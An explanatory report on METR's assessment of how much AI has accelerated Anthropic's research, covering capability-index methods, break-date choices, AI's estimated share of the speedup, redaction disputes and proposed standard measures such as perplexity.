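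According to a METR summary quoted by the blogger Zvi, Anthropic shared with METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently it trained its models, computing power by type of training, headcount, code output, spending on agents, and surveys of its teams. Some of the data linked progress to particular employees. The unreleased models included three that METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express reports that their training finished between July and October.

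Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information that it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics for the same reason. METR also relied on the company's own experts, two of whom met with METR frequently, collected data, did some of the analysis and gave feedback. METR believes that nobody at Anthropic knows more than these two about measuring this acceleration. Their help probably prevented misunderstandings, but it also gave the company some influence over how METR saw the data.

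Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Rapid progress might attract investors but alarm regulators, so it isn't obvious which result the company would have preferred.

### How an index combines benchmarks

Models eventually saturate any single benchmark, so a capability index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's public index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, uses 37 benchmarks, according to Todd. METR used Anthropic's own version, the AECI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the method, describes the AECI as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

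Both indices use item response theory, a method from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams. It estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark at the same time. A common form is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where P is the model's score on a benchmark, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. When C equals D, the model scores 50%.

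Suppose two benchmarks have difficulties of 140 and 155, and *a* is 0.2 for both. A model with a capability of 140 scores 50% on the first and 5% on the second. A model with a capability of 155 scores 95% and 50%. If a third model took only the harder benchmark and scored 27%, its estimated capability would be 150. The index can therefore rank models that took different tests, as long as enough other models took both. Few results link Anthropic's internal benchmarks to Epoch AI's public ones, so scores on the two indexes aren't directly comparable.

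Nobody can confirm that a rise from 140 to 150 represents as much improvement as a rise from 150 to 160, because the improvement each point represents depends on the formula. If points are easier to gain near the top of the scale, steady improvement will look like acceleration.

### Comparing two slopes

To measure acceleration, an analyst plots the scores against time and fits two straight lines, one before a chosen date and one after. The acceleration is the second slope divided by the first. For example, if scores rose by 15 points a year before the date and 30 points a year after it, the acceleration is 2x.

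The choice of break date can greatly change the estimated acceleration. Anthropic tried several dates in its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview. With the break at the release of Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, an acceleration of 1.86x. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.3x. But Mythos Preview came out only two months after Opus 4.6, so the second figure depends heavily on one model.

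METR compared growth before and after October 2025 and estimated an acceleration of 1.9x, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimates ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x when METR varied the choices in its analysis. Some reasonable-looking choices therefore nearly eliminate the acceleration, which makes the estimate less certain than the confidence interval alone suggests.

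The unreleased models also affect the result. Zvi points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic's scores jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise rose at the old rate. For example, suppose an index normally rises by 15 points a year, and one unusually large model adds another eight. Scores rise by 23 points that year, which looks like an acceleration of about 1.5x, but the next year they rise by 15 again.

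With the unreleased models included, a single jump no longer fits the data well, which is fairly good evidence for a lasting change. However, this evidence comes from only a few recent models, and points at the end of a trend strongly influence its slope.

METR got only 1.4x when it included models from all developers. It suggests that Anthropic's early scores may understate how fast the company was improving, which would make 1.9x too high. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's own scores the better measure. The comparison may also be uneven because other companies' strongest unreleased models don't appear in public data.

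### How other estimates compare

Anthropic's system cards had already reported somewhat smaller accelerations than METR did. Infobae reports that METR attributed the gap between its figure and the one for Claude Haiku 5.5 to its use of newer, unreleased models.

| Estimate | What it covers | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best public score from any developer, before and after April 2024 | about 1.9x |
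| Anthropic, Mythos Preview system card | Anthropic's index, with the break at Opus 4.5 | 1.86x |
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 system card | Progress as of about six weeks before METR's report | at least 1.5x |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | Progress without the newest unreleased models | 1.7x |
| METR, main estimate | Anthropic's index, including unreleased models | 1.9x |
| METR, alternative | Models from all developers | 1.4x |

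Each estimate averages over many months, and a few new models can change it, so the increase from 1.5x to 1.9x within weeks doesn't mean Anthropic sped up that much in those weeks.

Epoch AI and METR both report accelerations of about 1.9x, but these are separate events. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so nearly all of that baseline falls within Epoch AI's faster period. If Anthropic had followed the public trend throughout, the two accelerations together would make its progress about 3.6 times as fast as before 2024.

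That may overstate Anthropic's acceleration because, as METR acknowledges, the company's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If its normal rate was 25% higher than METR measured, for example, the acceleration would be about 1.5x instead of 1.9x.

The 2024 acceleration also had little to do with coding agents, which were not yet common. Epoch AI links it to reinforcement learning and to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) instead fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration, again driven by reasoning models. A new training method can therefore double the pace of progress without AI doing the research, so METR needed separate evidence of what caused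 the acceleration at Anthropic.

### How much of it is due to AI

METR is confident that training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Anthropic kept using more of it, but METR found that compute didn't grow faster than before, and steady growth can't explain why progress sped up. For example, if training compute quadruples every year and each quadrupling adds eight points to the index, compute adds eight points a year both before and after the acceleration, so any increase in the slope must come from something else.

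That leaves better algorithms, better data, more experiments, more staff and AI itself. Bot Mutiny reports METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, a figure METR calls substantially uncertain. METR had access to headcount and records of who had contributed to the company's progress, which would help it judge how much was due to hiring. It also found the interviews and surveys consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress. Because of the redactions, the public can't follow the reasoning much further.

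METR had reason to expect no large acceleration, because research has diminishing returns and depends heavily on computing power. To speed up substantially, a lab would need much more of some other input. AI labour is an obvious candidate, since Anthropic's use of it grew enormously over the same period. This makes METR's explanation plausible, but the pace of research and the use of AI labour may have risen for separate reasons.

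The 80% also applies only to the acceleration in October 2026. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the faster period began, and that AI's share has grown since. AI's average share over the whole year would therefore be lower.

If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI's added contribution would be 1.2 times as fast as before. AI then speeds it up by a factor of 2/1.2, or about 1.7. This slightly understates AI's total effect, because Anthropic's staff already had some help from AI during the baseline period.

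Anthropic's staff reported a 12x productivity gain in Slack polls and interviews, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave this figure little weight. It considers the polls very weak evidence, Infobae reports, because people answered with little effort and because one person's gain isn't the same as a gain for the whole company. METR (2026) had raised similar doubts about a smaller staff survey in its May review.

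Even so, the 12x figure doesn't contradict METR's estimate. At the conversion rates that Redwood Research and Anthropic have given, a true uplift of 12x would make progress between 1.6 and 2.9 times as fast. That range is wide enough to fit many other results too.

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. According to KSL, METR understands that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. But Anthropic researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon. The finding that AI mainly assists people fits the company's automation index, in which no work reached the top level in August. It also shows that progress can speed up considerably while people still run the research.

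### What could make the estimate wrong

uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the opening of METR's report, includes its main reasons for doubt. METR may have overestimated the acceleration if it gave too little weight to causes other than AI, to the index's focus on tasks that are easy to check, or to the slow baseline. It may have underestimated the acceleration if some growth rates have risen again recently, or if the automation of further research tasks is about to speed up progress more. The index has also sometimes risen more slowly than AI's effects on the real world.

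The focus on easily checked tasks is probably the most important of these objections, and METR says it is less certain how much the acceleration applies to broader and vaguer tasks. An acceleration limited to well-specified tasks could still help a great deal with implementing experiments and fixing code, but it would help less with choosing what to study.

Most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment came to believe in an acceleration of about 2x, but significant disagreement remained. Zvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. Zvi wasn't surprised by METR's result, and thinks anyone who was should ask why they had discounted what the labs' own staff were saying.

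Forecasts based on the report are less certain than its estimate of the present rate. METR tentatively sees no bottleneck in the next 12 months and concluded there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But some bottlenecks appear only after other work speeds up, as code review did at Anthropic, so data from 2026 may not show what will limit research in 2027.

Zvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Todd, whom Zvi quotes, instead extrapolated Anthropic's automation data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. But half a year of data can't establish whether the trend will hold near full automation, where the remaining tasks are likely to be the hardest to automate.

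### A threshold at two

Whether the speedup is slightly below or slightly above 2x matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling caused by AI as a warning sign. In its public Risk Report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga (2026). Anthropic added that it was less confident of this than before, partly because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

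METR also read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2x. METR calculated from the private data that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97x. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

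Both phrases accurately describe 1.97, but they give very different impressions. The estimate could easily be off by several tenths, so whether it falls above or below 2 is almost a matter of chance. Publishing the estimate with its range would have avoided the problem. KSL reports that METR told readers the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. After reading the assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

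This depends partly on how one reads "caused by AI". METR's central estimates meet the condition if AI only has to be the main cause of a doubling, but not if AI has to double the pace by itself, because they imply that AI alone contributes a factor of about 1.7. If AI's share is 80%, the total acceleration would have to be about 2.7x, near the top of METR's range, for AI's own contribution to reach 2x.

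### Evidence the public can't check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted information. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal. Zvi infers that the redacted material makes a stronger case than the published index scores. He may be right, since METR says it found the material more informative. But METR also says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it into one picture. So the full report might inform outsiders better without settling their disagreements.

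Brinsa complains that the public received a verdict without the evidence behind it, and Zvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing a guide to faster AI development would increase the risks METR is worried about. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, though by how much was hard to determine. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stands in relation to its safety policy.

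The argument for secrecy is stronger for a description of a new training method, which could help a competitor, than for a yearly growth rate or the share of progress that Anthropic attributes to hiring. Those numbers seem unlikely to help a competitor much, although a lab might learn from them which investments work.

### Proposals for standard measures

METR could study Anthropic in this depth only because the company invited it. A CSET workshop in July 2025 concluded that increasingly automated AI research could be a source of "major strategic surprise", and a government that depends on voluntary disclosure could be among those surprised. METR proposed measuring how far leading American developers had automated their research and how much they relied on AI in its 2025 recommendations for the US government's AI Action Plan. In October 2026 it followed with a list of broad questions about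 acceleration that it thinks the public needs answered to judge the risk of losing control of AI.

Anthropic has called on other developers to regularly publish metrics like its own. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* reports that the company wants a public methodology so people can compare the numbers over time and potentially between labs. Anthropic concedes that no standard method exists yet.

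OpenAI has suggested a different measure. Zvi, in *AI #196*, reports that in November 2026 it published how the perplexity of its pre-trained models had improved over time, asked other labs to do the same, and proposed using the measure to help pace AI development. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If it gave every correct token a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. Lower is better.

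Perplexity takes little compute to measure, and it doesn't require anyone to write new tasks or judge answers. Labs would still have to agree on a unit of measurement. Suppose one model splits a word into two tokens and gives each a probability of one in three, while another treats the word as a single token with a probability of one in nine. Both predict the word equally well, but their perplexities per token are 3 and 9. Measuring per character would solve this. The labs would also need test text that none of their models had seen in training.

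A bigger limitation is that perplexity tracks only pre-training, so it would largely miss gains from reinforcement learning, which Epoch AI considers a likely reason for the 2024 acceleration. A capability index covers both kinds of training, but it depends on which benchmarks its makers choose and how much labs train their models to do well on them. Using both measures would be more informative, because an acceleration in the index but not in perplexity would suggest that the gains came after pre-training.

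Whatever measures labs adopt, they would have to agree in advance on which models count, how to date them and where the earlier period ends. Such choices moved METR's estimate from 1.1x to 2.9x, so a lab that made them after seeing the results could pick the ones that produced the trend it wanted. Unreleased models are the hardest to cover, because they best show the current rate and labs are least willing to discuss them. Outside evaluators could check these models' scores without publishing them. Anthropic has committed to hosting such evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he supports giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's.
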